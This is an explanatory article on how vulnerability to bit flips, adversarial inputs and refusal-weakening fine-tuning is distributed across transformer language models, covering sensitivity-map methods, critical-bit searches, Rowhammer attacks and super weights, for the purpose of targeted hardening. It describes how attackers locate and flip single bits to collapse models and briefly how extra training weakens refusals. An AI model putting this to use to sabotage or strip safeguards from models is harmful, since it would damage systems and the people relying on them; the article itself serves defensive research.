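# Localised and distributed vulnerability in transformer models, and what it means for targeted hardening

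## What does it mean for a model's vulnerability to be localised or spread out?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Disturbing those numbers, or the text the model reads, can spoil its output, and the damage depends a great deal on where the disturbance occurs. One wrong digit usually has no noticeable effect, but in certain places it can make the model repeat the same string whatever the question. Researchers therefore measure how much a given disturbance to each part of the model harms it, and record the results in a table or plot called a sensitivity map.

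People who run these models would like to use maps of where a model is vulnerable to save money on protection. The textbook remedy for unreliable hardware is to run three copies of everything and take a majority vote, which triples the work. A defender who can protect only part of the model needs to know whether some part is worth protecting first, and whether the model is safe once that part is protected. The answer to the first question can be yes while the answer to the second is no, and treating them as one question causes a good deal of confusion.

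### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, numbered from 0 at the input. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a token draw on information from the tokens before it, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The MLP widens the list, applies a simple nonlinear function, then shrinks the result back to the model's main width using a weight matrix called the down-projection. Normalisation layers rescale the numbers before attention and before the MLP to keep them within a workable range. After the last layer, the output head turns the final list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model chooses its next token from those scores. Here, a component is any one of these parts, such as one layer's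 attention weights or one MLP matrix.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) studied how faults spread through three language models, including Google's Gemma-7B. Gemma-7B has 28 layers, each with a down-projection matrix measuring 3,072 by 24,576. Each of these matrices holds about 75 million weights, slightly less than 1% of the model's 8.54 billion, and all 28 together hold about a quarter.

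Attention and the MLP do not overwrite the list they receive. They add to it. If x is the list entering a layer, then

h = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x′ = h + MLP(Norm(h))

and x′ goes on to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. It is also the route by which damage travels: if a fault adds an error e to one MLP's output, the next layer receives x′ + e, and so the error reaches everything downstream. Later layers may then drown it out or make it worse. When Huang and colleagues corrupted computed values at different depths, accuracy held roughly steady for faults in the early and middle layers and dropped for faults in the last three or four. Their explanation is that an early error still has many layers ahead of it that can correct it, and a late one does not.

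### How a computer stores a weight

Computers store each weight as a row of binary digits, or bits. BF16, a common format for language models, uses sixteen bits per weight. One gives the sign, eight give an exponent E, and seven give a fraction F. For ordinary values, the weight equals ±2^(E−127) × (1 + F/128).

INT8 stores each weight as an eight-bit whole number, which a scale factor converts back into a weight. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses one scale factor per matrix, equal to the matrix's largest weight (ignoring sign) divided by 127. The leftmost bit of the whole number counts for −128, and the rest count for 64, 32 and so on down to 1.

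A bit flip changes one stored digit from 0 to 1 or back. For example, if the largest weight in an INT8 matrix is 1.27, one step is worth 0.01, and the computer stores a weight of 0.5 as 50.

| Bit flipped | In BF16, 0.5 becomes | In INT8, 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The last bit | 0.504 | 0.51 |
| The sign bit | −0.5 | −0.78 |
| The bit next to the sign | about 1.7 × 10^38 | 1.14 |

The enormous number in the BF16 column comes from the exponent. In a weight with magnitude below 1, the top exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128. INT8 has no exponent bits, so flipping one bit moves a weight by at most 128 quantisation steps, which is roughly the size of the largest weight in the matrix.

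Experimental results match the arithmetic, at least on average. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) cites earlier simulations in which integer weights withstood random errors better than floating-point ones. Huang and colleagues likewise rank integers first for recovery and BF16, a floating-point format, last. They also tested FP16, which has a shorter exponent than BF16, by flipping one bit position at a time while Microsoft's Phi model answered yes-or-no questions. Accuracy fell to about 63% when they flipped the top exponent bit but stayed above 80% for every other position.

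But the INT8 limit does not guarantee safety. Wang and colleagues flipped single INT8 bits in Meta's Llama-2-7B and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity was 8.43 before any bits were flipped. One search method picked 64 bits, and flipping any one of 61 of them raised perplexity above 1,000.

A bounded change to a weight can do that much harm because its effect also depends on the input the weight receives. A weight multiplies its input x, so an error ΔW in the weight changes the result by x·ΔW. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) traces catastrophic failures in OPT-125M, a small language model, to weights fed by one channel whose values reached about 6, while values in neighbouring channels mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The same flip therefore changes the output some thirty times as much there as in a weight fed by a neighbouring channel. Such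 channels are called activation outliers.

### Four kinds of disturbance

Soft errors are random, temporary hardware faults that alter a stored or computed value. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, list particle strikes and swings in voltage or temperature among the causes. For example, a high-energy particle might change one bit in a graphics processor (GPU) running a language model on a satellite. Such a change usually has no noticeable effect. In the random-flip trials of *Rotated Robustness*, most runs stayed near normal perplexity, though five passed 100 and the worst reached 6,442. Because these faults occur at random locations, it makes sense to measure the average harm across many locations, while also tracking the rare severe failures.

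A chosen fault is a bit flip at a place an attacker has selected. The best-known means is Rowhammer, a weakness of DRAM, the usual main memory of computers. Accessing one row of cells rapidly and repeatedly makes charge leak from neighbouring rows until bits there flip, so an attacker can alter data without permission to write to it. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, used Rowhammer on an NVIDIA GPU and cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80% with a single flipped bit.

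Protecting all of the memory with error correction no longer removes the need to map where a model is vulnerable. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, and NVIDIA recommends it as the main defence. But Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced errors of two and three bits at once, which the error correction on these workstation GPUs cannot repair. A security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, therefore warns administrators not to treat error correction as a complete mitigation by itself.

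An adversarial input changes the text a model receives, not its hardware or weights. For example, someone replaces one word of a film review with a near-synonym, and the model's classification switches from positive to negative even though any human reader would see the same opinion. The change enters at layer 0 with the text, so locating the model's weakness means finding the layers in which a tiny difference grows into a large one.

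The last kind is interference with refusal behaviour. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and further training can weaken this behaviour. Mackey-Laws (2026), in *Researchers get AI ‘drunk’ to expose new cyber security risks in chatbots*, reports that a team led by the University of New South Wales found language models more likely to answer harmful questions and leak secrets after extra training on drunken text. Perplexity could easily fail to reflect this damage, since a model that complies when it should refuse may still write good prose.

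There is no reason to expect a model to be sensitive to these four kinds of disturbance in the same places. A matrix that is fragile under bit flips could be irrelevant to refusal, so applying a result about one kind of disturbance to another requires new evidence.

### Concentrated or confined

Suppose a search of a model finds 100 critical bits (bits that can each wreck the model's accuracy when flipped alone), and 60 of them are in one matrix. Vulnerability in this model is concentrated, meaning that a few components hold most of the weak points. How surprising this is depends on the size of the matrix, since chance alone would put about 60 critical bits there if it held 60% of the model's weights, but only about one if it held 1%. Vulnerability would be confined to the matrix only if there were no harmful weak points outside it, and here there are 40.

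Making that matrix perfectly safe would work well against soft errors. If p is the chance that a fault hits a given bit and d is the damage it does there, the expected damage is the sum of p × d over all bits. Coverage is the share of that sum that falls on protected bits. If the 100 critical bits are equally likely to flip, equally harmful and responsible for all the damage, coverage is 60%, so protecting this one matrix removes 60% of the expected damage.

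The defender has gained nothing against an attacker who needs only one bit and can find and flip any of the remaining 40. Such an attacker cares about the largest d still unprotected, not the sum, and that maximum is as large as before. Even if 99 of the 100 bits were in the protected matrix, raising coverage to 99%, the attacker could still flip the last one.

Real attackers fall somewhere in between, because hardware does not let them flip any bit they choose. GPUHammer found only eight flippable bits across four tested memory banks, and at that rate removing 60 of 100 targets might well spoil an attack. But GPUThor has since produced at least 72,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction switched off, so the hardware limit is less reassuring than it was in 2025.

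"Concentrated" and "confined" also need different evidence. Counting the weak points found and seeing where they lie is enough to show that vulnerability is concentrated. The claim that it is confined to named components covers every place outside them, so one counterexample disproves it, but failing to find one does not prove it. Wang and colleagues used five methods to pick 64 candidate bits each in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model. Four of the methods picked no bit that raised perplexity as far as 100. A search using only those methods would have missed the four bits that did, all picked by the fifth method, including three that raised perplexity past 1,000.

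Much of the dispute over targeted hardening, the practice of protecting or retraining only the components that a sensitivity map marks as weak, is about how localised vulnerability is. Supporters start from the fact that sensitivity is uneven. Circuit designers have long hardened selectively because, as *FT-Pilot* (2026) explains, some elements of a circuit matter far more to its reliability than others, so hardening those is more efficient than hardening everything. *ESupNNet* (2026) describes the same approach in image-recognition networks, where engineers injected faults to find the critical layers and then triplicated only those. For language models, Huang and colleagues estimate that checksums (arithmetic checks that expose a corrupted result) on about 31% of the matrix computation would deal with 80% to 90% of the accuracy lost to faults. These arguments assume that a small share of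 the model accounts for a large share of the damage, though not necessarily all of it, and that faults occur at random rather than where an attacker chooses.

In *SBFA*, a study of single bit flips in language models, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) argue that protecting one component may do little for robustness because other components also contain critical bits. This could be true even if sensitivity is very uneven, since a model with one especially weak matrix may be just as easy to break once that matrix is protected. The argument holds only if the attacker can find and reach the remaining weak points and the defender protects only the first component.

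## How is a sensitivity map of a transformer built?

Guo and colleagues base their argument on a map that shows critical bits in several components. A different method might have found fewer of them or found them elsewhere. Some researchers build these maps by disturbing a model and measuring the damage. Others calculate a score for each weight and disturb only the weights with the highest scores.

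### Fault injection

The direct method is fault injection. Researchers damage one component, measure how much worse the model does on a set of test questions, then restore the component and move on to the next. They can flip a bit, add random noise or delete the component's whole output. Research on refusal also uses weight transplants, in which a component from one model replaces its counterpart in another.

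Huang and colleagues built a fault-injection tool called LLMFI, which flips one bit per run at a place and moment the user chooses. It imitates a memory fault by corrupting a weight just before the model uses it, and a computation fault by corrupting a value the model has just computed. The model always picks its highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random, so any difference between two runs comes from the fault.

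To compare layers, the researchers changed only the layer and kept the type of component, the position within it and the bit number fixed. With no faults, Microsoft's Phi scored 85.2% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Computation faults in any of its first 29 layers lowered its score to between 81.3% and 82.2%, and faults in the last three lowered it to between 80.2% and 80.4%. The late layers are therefore consistently more vulnerable, but only by one or two percentage points.

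LLMFI alters numbers in the model's software, whereas real faults occur in circuits. Simulating the circuits would be more accurate, but it is extremely slow, and manufacturers rarely publish the designs of recent GPUs. Chai and colleagues worked at a level between the two, flipping bits in the registers that GPU instructions read. This also produces memory address errors, which a tool that changes only weights and computed values cannot simulate. Address errors caused 11% of the 200 silent failures they examined, in which the run finished normally but gave a wrong output.

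They define a component's vulnerability as a ratio:

vulnerability = runs with a wrong final output ÷ runs in which the component's own output changed

If faults change an MLP's output in 200 runs and the model's final output is wrong in ten of them, the MLP scores 0.05. The output head scored highest in all six models tested, but it is not necessarily the best component to protect, because expected damage also depends on how often faults hit each component, which the score leaves out. The score also counts any changed token as an error, even if the new answer is just as good.

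Differences between layers can also be due to chance. Chai and colleagues injected 5,000 faults per model, or about 139 per layer in the 36-layer GPT2-large if the faults were spread evenly. With that sample size, a layer with a true error rate of 5% could easily have a measured rate anywhere from 1% to 9%. The tallest peaks on their layer maps, near 30%, are too high to be sampling noise, but many of the smaller ones could be.

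Fault injection works well for comparing a few dozen layers, but it is too slow to check every bit. Guo and colleagues needed 788 seconds on one GPU to test 100 bit flips in Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model with 14.8 billion weights. In BF16 those weights hold about 237 billion bits, and testing them all at that speed would take nearly 60,000 years.

### Keeping one layer free of faults

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, turned the test round. They exposed a whole vision transformer, which classifies images, to random bit flips. Then they kept a single layer free of faults and measured how much accuracy came back:

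vulnerability factor = accuracy with only this layer fault-free − accuracy with no protection

For example, if faults cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, and keeping layer 5 free of faults raises it to 66%, layer 5 has a factor of 6 percentage points.

This is more useful than the ratio to a defender against soft errors, because it measures the benefit of protecting the layer. It also depends on the layer's size as well as its fragility. Xue and colleagues injected faults into individual multiplications and additions, so a layer that does twice as much arithmetic receives about twice as many faults. They found less variation between layers in four vision transformers than in two ResNets, an older design of image classifier. They suggest this is partly because a transformer's layers all do similar amounts of computation. A map of this kind could therefore look even although some weights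 are very fragile, if those weights were spread evenly across the layers.

The result also depends on the fault rate. Suppose a model has 12 layers, and faults in each layer independently ruin 30% of its answers. Only 1.4% of answers survive all 12 layers. Making one layer fault-free raises this to 2.0%, a gain of 0.6 points. If each layer ruined only 2% of answers, making one fault-free would gain 1.6 points. The test would give the lower factor to layers that do 15 times as much damage. Xue and colleagues avoided such extremes by choosing fault rates at which the model lost 10%, 20% or 30% of its accuracy.

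### Scores based on gradients

Since nobody can test every bit, researchers looking for critical bits need a cheap way to guess which ones are worth testing. The usual guide is the gradient, the rate at which the model's error (its loss) changes when one weight moves slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients of all its weights. The first-order score multiplies each gradient by the size of the change, ignoring signs:

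score = |gradient| × |change in the weight|

Guo and colleagues use a version called ImpactScore. For each weight, it takes the largest change a single bit flip can make while keeping the weight within the range of values already in its layer.

Flipping the sign of a weight of 0.5 changes it by 1.0, so with a gradient of 0.02 it scores 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.02. Another weight has a gradient of 0.5, but the largest permitted flip changes it by only 0.01, so it scores 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The second weight ranks lower even though the loss is 25 times as sensitive to small changes in it.

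Unfortunately, a gradient is only reliable for small changes, and the most dangerous flips are large ones. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, point out that training pushes gradients towards zero. A trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is level but a long step in any direction leads uphill. They therefore add a term for curvature, h, which measures how quickly the slope itself changes:

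change in loss ≈ gradient × change + ½ × h × change²

A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of zero and a curvature of 0.4 has a first-order score of zero, so a search that uses this score would never test it. But flipping the weight's sign changes it by 1.0, and the formula predicts a rise in loss of ½ × 0.4 × 1.0² = 0.2, ten times the highest score in the earlier example. For a change of 0.01, the curvature term would add only 0.00002.

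Flipping the sign of a weight w changes it by 2w, so if the gradient is zero, the predicted rise in loss is 2hw², where h is the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. If curvature is about the same throughout a layer, flipping the largest weights does the most damage, so weights can be ranked by size alone. Ranking by size is the simpler of two methods that Galil and colleagues propose. The other adds information from one forward and one backward pass on a random input. It uses the squared gradient as a stand-in for curvature, which takes a lot of computation to calculate, and ignores interactions between weights.

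Even with curvature included, the method cannot predict the effect of the very largest weight changes. Flipping the top exponent bit of a BF16 weight can turn 0.5 into about 10^38, and measurements near 0.5 do not predict the effect of such a jump. Guo and colleagues exclude these flips with their range limit, partly because defenders could spot them easily and partly because they often crash the program. The limit is reasonable in a study of stealthy attackers, but random faults can exceed it, so a map built this way is a poor guide to soft errors.

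Ignoring signs causes another problem. A flip moves a weight in one direction, and the gradient predicts that some flips will lower the loss. These rank as high as equally large flips that should raise it. For all these reasons, Guo and colleagues use the score only to draw up a shortlist. They test the 100 highest-scoring flips on 100 questions and count those that push accuracy below chance.

### Scores without gradients

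Calculating gradients takes a lot of memory. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Invisible Hands* that it takes about 68 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, roughly twice what their own method uses. One way to avoid gradients is to go back to fault injection on a coarser scale. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes a search that simulates bit flips in each attention and MLP matrix separately and records the effect without a backward pass.

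Almalky and colleagues use activations instead, the values that pass through the model as it runs. They start by looking for the layer that changes the spread of these values most. If σ is the standard deviation of the values leaving a layer, then

layer score = |σ after this layer − σ after the previous layer|

Within the layer that scores highest, each weight gets a score of its own:

weight score = |weight| × size of the input it receives

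The size of an input channel is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values over the sample text. A weight of 0.1 fed by a channel of norm 60 scores 6, while a weight of 1.0 fed by a channel of norm 2 scores 2. The search therefore favours weights fed by activation outliers, where a given error in a weight changes the output most.

The layer score has a weaker justification. It measures what a layer does in the undamaged model, and it is a hypothesis that damaging the highest-scoring layer will do the most harm. The method also looks for weak points only in that layer, so its results cannot show whether vulnerability is confined there.

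Almalky and colleagues repeated the search with four public datasets and got nearly the same weights each time, which shows that the choice of text hardly affects the result. But a search that misses a weak point with one dataset could easily miss it with the other three. The researchers acknowledge that the top-scoring weight may be neither the best target nor the only one, so they test a shortlist of high scorers individually.

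### A map for any architecture

All these methods need adapting to each model, and many newer models replace some or all of their attention with other mechanisms. In *LayerTracer*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to build one kind of map that works for all of these models. They disturb the output of each layer's main processing component, such as its attention, with masking and noise of the same strength in every layer, and compare the model's final next-token probabilities before and after.

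Their measure of the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the original set of probabilities, Q the disturbed set and M the average of the two, then

JS = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) adds up P × log(P/M) over all tokens. JS is zero when the two sets are identical. If a model gives two possible tokens 90% and 10%, and the disturbance makes it 50% and 50%, JS is about 0.10 with natural logarithms. The layer with the highest value is the "vulnerable layer".

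This measure needs no correct answers, so it works on any text, but it measures change rather than harm. If the disturbance had moved the probabilities to 51% and 49%, JS would have been nearly as large, but the model would still have picked the same token.

Wu and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, using 500 examples from a dataset of synonyms and antonyms. In the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, the early and late layers were much more sensitive than the middle ones. The map was flatter at 8 and 14 billion parameters, and they conclude that larger models are more evenly robust. They measure evenness by the standard deviation of JS across layers, which could explain part of this result. If every layer's JS halves, the standard deviation halves too, even though the shape of the map stays the same. All four models are ordinary transformers, so the method remains untested on other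 architectures.

A flat map of this kind reveals little about a model's vulnerability to bit flips. Guo and colleagues found 40 critical bits in the BF16 version of Qwen3-14B, one of the models with a flat map. The two results are compatible because masking shows how much a model depends on a component's normal output, while a bit flip can make the component produce an abnormal one. A model might work well without a component that could still break it by adding a huge number to the residual stream.

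### Five searches compared

If the scores were accurate, different searches of the same model should find similar numbers of damaging bits. Wang and colleagues ran their five search methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and each method picked 64 bits per model. They stored the attacked weights in INT8, flipped the bits one at a time, and restored the original weights after each test.

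Two of the methods, from Galil and colleagues, rank weights by size with or without a gradient pass, and were restricted here to layers 0 to 4. Another, the activation method of Almalky and colleagues, was restricted to one layer. The remaining two were an evolutionary search and a progressive search, which flips the most damaging bit it can find, recalculates the gradients and repeats. In each cell of the table, the left number is how many of the 64 flips raised perplexity to 1,000 or more, and the right number is how many cut accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, by at least half.

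| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Weight size with one gradient pass | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 12 |
| Activations | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Evolutionary | 61 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 48 / 62 |
| Progressive | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 6 / 44 |

The weight-size method finds no more than one weak point in any of these models. The evolutionary search finds more than one in Llama-2 and Mistral, but misses the dangerous bits in Gemma-2 that the progressive search finds. So a study may report few weak points because the model has few, or because the search missed others.

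Wang and colleagues still consider Gemma-2 less vulnerable overall than the other two, and suggest that differences in activation outliers might partly explain why. They may well be right, since five quite different methods found so little, but 320 picks are a tiny sample of a model with over two billion weights.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the search methods were designed to find sets of bits that do damage together, whereas Wang and colleagues tested each bit alone. An attacker also does not need a high success rate, so a search can serve an attacker well even if it is nearly useless for mapping sensitivity. In an INT4 version of Llama-2-7B, for example, Almalky and colleagues raised perplexity from 13.8 to 665 by flipping a single bit.

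The results of a search also depend on which layers it covers. When Galil and colleagues ranked weights by size in the first five layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, two sign flips reduced its accuracy to zero. When they allowed all layers, it took seven. An accurate ranking should do at least as well with more weights to choose from, so size is an imperfect guide to damage. A map of only the first five layers would have made Qwen3-4B look robust, because 30 flips there removed only 2.3% of its accuracy, while 14 flips chosen from all layers reduced it to zero.

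### The measure of harm

The two measures in the table also disagree surprisingly often. On Llama-2, the evolutionary search found 61 flips that wrecked perplexity but only one that halved accuracy. The accuracy threshold probably explains much of this difference. Llama-2 normally answers 47.1% of the questions correctly, and guessing among four options gives 25%. Even a flip that reduced the model to guessing would lower its accuracy by only 47% in relative terms, just short of half. Mistral starts at 64.1%, so the same drop to guessing would lower its accuracy by 61% and count as a severe failure.

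Accuracy can also miss damage. For at least 14 of the progressive search's 64 flips in Llama-2, the model gave the same answer, usually "A", to more than half the questions, yet its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. Accuracy also has little room to fall when a model already scores poorly. Huang and colleagues found that faults barely affected accuracy on a multilingual test, which they attribute to the models' weak grasp of languages other than English. A sensitivity map based on that test would overstate the models' robustness.

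The type of task can even reverse which fault does more damage. Averaged over three models, a computation fault while the model was producing its first token cut accuracy on yes-or-no questions by 4.2 points, and a memory fault cut it by 0.6. On programming problems, the memory fault cut accuracy by 5.0 points and the computation fault by 4.0. A yes-or-no answer depends almost entirely on the first token, so a passing error there is enough to spoil it. A memory fault corrupts a weight, which affects every one of the many tokens in a program.

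Number formats matter at least as much. Guo and colleagues counted the critical bits on their shortlists for MMLU and for SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative:

| Model and format | MMLU | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BF16 | 52 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, INT8 weights only | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, BF16 | 22 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, INT8 weights only | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, INT8 and remaining BF16 weights | 22 | 6 |

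The last two rows describe the same stored model. Converting a model to INT8 usually leaves some small components, such as the normalisation layers, in BF16. Gemma-3-12B has 22 critical bits on MMLU when the search includes these components and appears to have none when it doesn't, so a defender who mapped only the INT8 matrices would miss all 22.

The larger counts are probably too low, because the shortlist stops at 100 flips. When 59 of the 100 highest-scoring flips are critical, some of the next hundred very likely are too. The test is also rather short, at 100 questions. A model reduced to guessing on MMLU would score below 25% nearly half the time by luck, so the number of borderline cases that count as critical is partly random.

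### Faults in combination

Nearly all these maps are built by testing one fault at a time, but faults can cancel out or add up. Suppose two weights of 1 and −1 each receive an input of 3. Flipping the sign of the first changes the output by −6, and flipping the second changes it by +6, so flipping both changes nothing. Galil and colleagues found this cancellation in image classifiers, where a second flip in the same small filter often repaired some of the damage from the first.

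For random faults, maps built by testing one fault at a time may be good enough, because the failure rate when several occur together is about what the single-fault rate would predict. Chai and colleagues found that a single fault caused a crash or a wrong output in 21.7% of runs, averaged over their models. If eight faults acted independently, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.783^8 = 86% of runs. The measured rate with eight faults was 85.6%.

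The gap is more serious for faults chosen by an attacker than for random ones. Guo and colleagues found no single bit flip in the INT8 weights of Gemma-3-12B that pushed its MMLU accuracy below chance, but five flips together cut it from 64% to 4%. A map of single critical bits would have been blank for those weights. Checking every combination directly is infeasible, since Qwen3-14B alone has about 10^20 pairs of weights.

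## Where do the most sensitive weights lie, and why there?

### Maps of critical bits

Guo and colleagues plotted the critical bits in two models and found them concentrated in both. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many are in the down-projection matrix of layer 1, which holds only 0.7% of the model's weights. A search that excluded this matrix, the model's weakest, still found critical bits elsewhere, so the vulnerability is not confined to it. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the critical bits cluster deeper, in layers 11 to 17 of 48.

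The same researchers counted critical bits in seven models, each in BF16 and INT8. These are the counts for MMLU, the set of exam questions:

| Model | BF16 | INT8 matrices only | INT8 matrices and remaining BF16 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 0 | 22 |
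| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 | 2 |

The number of critical bits does not consistently rise with model size. In BF16, the smallest model has more than the largest, and three models of seven or eight billion weights have 8, 38 and 52. Guo and colleagues suggest that architecture and training data matter too. The counts do not measure how common critical bits are in each model, because every shortlist has 100 flips regardless of model size.

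As the last two columns show, the search of Qwen3-1.7B found 2 critical bits in the INT8 matrices and 62 once it included the small components left in BF16, such as normalisation layers. About 60 of the critical bits must therefore be in those components, which make up a tiny share of the model.

The scoring method also affects where the search finds critical bits. ImpactScore only allows flips that keep a weight within the range of its layer, so a wider range allows larger changes. For example, one flip turns a BF16 weight of 0.01 into 0.04, and another turns it into 0.16. If the largest weight in the layer is 0.1, only the first flip is allowed, a change of 0.03. If the largest is 1, the second is allowed too, a change of 0.15, and with the same gradient the weight scores five times as high. A few unusually large weights can therefore put more of the layer's other weights on the shortlist.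 The critical bits are real, since the researchers tested each one, but the clusters may look denser than they are.

Almalky and colleagues used a different score and also selected weights in layer 1, this time in Llama-2-7B. Layer 1 is the model's second layer, and their layer score peaks there. Their selection hardly depended on the dataset. Even in the larger Llama-2-13B, where some datasets added a few weights, the first two were always the same.

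The damage also carries over between tasks. When Guo and colleagues tested bit flips they had found with MMLU on film reviews and mathematical word problems, accuracy fell to zero in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. These bits matter to how the model works in general, so a defender would not need to search for sensitive bits again for every use.

Further training does not seem to move the weak points either. Wang and colleagues flipped the 64 bits that their evolutionary search had picked in Llama-2-7B in three models that add vision to it. The added training had changed the weights, but every one of the flips still at least halved accuracy on questions about images. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar result for OpenVLA, a robot-control model built on Llama-2-7B. The most damaging flips were again in layer 1, and three of them cut the robot's success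 rate to zero.

Layer 1 is not a weak spot in every transformer. In π0, another robot-control model covered by the same study, the most damaging bits were in the final layer of the part that generates movements. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), which flipped single bits in stored model files, found attention and the output layer especially sensitive, and flips in the output layer did the most damage overall. Some of the disagreement probably comes from where researchers looked. Wang and colleagues excluded the output head from their searches, and Almalky and colleagues searched only one layer, so neither study could have found a weak point in the output head.

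### Weights that receive unusually large inputs

The leading explanation for these clusters came from an experiment with random bit flips. *Rotated Robustness* stored OPT-125M in INT8 and gave each of the roughly 680 million bits in the model's main weight matrices a 0.03% chance of flipping, which means about 200,000 flips per trial. The model's perplexity is normally about 25. It stayed below 100 in 474 of 500 trials, mostly near its usual level, but rose above 100 in the other 26, which the paper counts as a collapse.

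The model can usually survive 200,000 flips, so when it collapses, the cause must be rare, especially damaging flips rather than the total number of errors. The researchers took some of the collapsed trials, narrowed down the flips responsible and replayed them one at a time. Some could wreck the model on their own. One, in layer 2, raised perplexity from 25 to about 2,480.

The traced flips all hit weights fed by channel 706, the outlier channel whose activations reach about thirty times those of its neighbours. The input multiplies any error in the weight, so a flip that changes a weight by 0.5 changes the output by 3 if the input is 6, but by only 0.1 if the input is 0.2. Later layers can probably absorb the smaller error.

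Large inputs cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the matrix that contained the traced flip, channel 706 feeds 3,072 weights. If flipping the top bit of any one of them were enough to cause a collapse, about 60% of the trials would have collapsed (1 − 0.9997^3,072). Only 5% did, which is the rate expected if the entire model had about 180 such bits. So most of the weights fed by channel 706 must tolerate a top-bit flip, and the effect of a flip presumably also depends on which output the error reaches and what later layers do with it.

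*Rotated Robustness* gives two more traced cases, both in much larger models. A single flip raised perplexity from about 5 to 21,800 in Llama-2-7B, and from about 6 to 428,000 in Qwen2.5-7B. Each damaged weight received the largest input channel in its matrix, out of 4,096 channels in the Llama model and 3,584 in the Qwen model. Channel 706 in OPT-125M ranked second of 768. Three randomly chosen weights would almost never all rank so high, so the link with outliers is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

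Three cases are too few to tell what share of critical bits has this cause. Changing the outliers gives better evidence. Rotating the activations, which spreads a large value over many channels, prevents most of these collapses.

Of the three traced weights, the one in OPT-125M is in the first matrix of an MLP, the one in Qwen2.5-7B is in a similar place, and the one in Llama-2-7B is in an attention matrix. None of them is in a down-projection. Outliers can therefore make weights dangerous in several types of component. Knowing where the largest outliers come from helps explain why so many of Llama-3.1's critical bits are in one down-projection.

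### Massive activations and super weights

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In Llama-2-7B they appear in only two of the 4,096 channels (1415 and 2533), and only at the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. Their values stay much the same whatever the text is about, and the model uses them as a kind of built-in constant. They cause later tokens to attend heavily to the tokens that carry them.

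Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, traced these activations to individual weights. In the original Llama-7B, setting one weight in the down-projection of layer 2 to zero cut average accuracy on seven tests from 70% to 35%, roughly the level of guessing, and raised perplexity from 5.7 to 1,211. When they restored that weight and instead set 7,000 of the largest other weights to zero, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

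They call such a weight a super weight. Most of the models they examined have at most three, and none has more than six. Removing a model's super weight shifts its predictions towards common words that carry little meaning. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. After the removal, the most likely next word was "the", at 9%.

The super weight in Llama-2-7B is in the down-projection of layer 1 and writes to channel 2533, one of the two channels where Sun and colleagues had found massive activations. Two groups, one starting from the activations and the other from the weights, therefore arrived at the same channel.

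Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, worked out how the MLP produces such large values. In Llama and many similar models, the MLP makes two widened versions of its input, passes one of them through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the two together number by number. The down-projection then shrinks the product back to the main width. If one input channel has a large value x, both versions grow in proportion to x, so their product grows with x²:

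output ≈ x² × (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …)

Each c is a column of the down-projection, scaled to length 1, and each a is a constant set by the weights. Doubling x makes the output about four times as large. In Llama-3.2-1B, when x is in channel 894, a single column accounts for nearly all the sum, and that column's largest entries are in exactly the channels where massive activations appear.

The input to this MLP has fairly ordinary values compared with its output. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and below 2 in every other channel, yet the output reached about 400. To test whether channel 894 was responsible, Mao and colleagues fed the MLP random numbers. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number to channel 894, but not when they moved it to either of two other channels.

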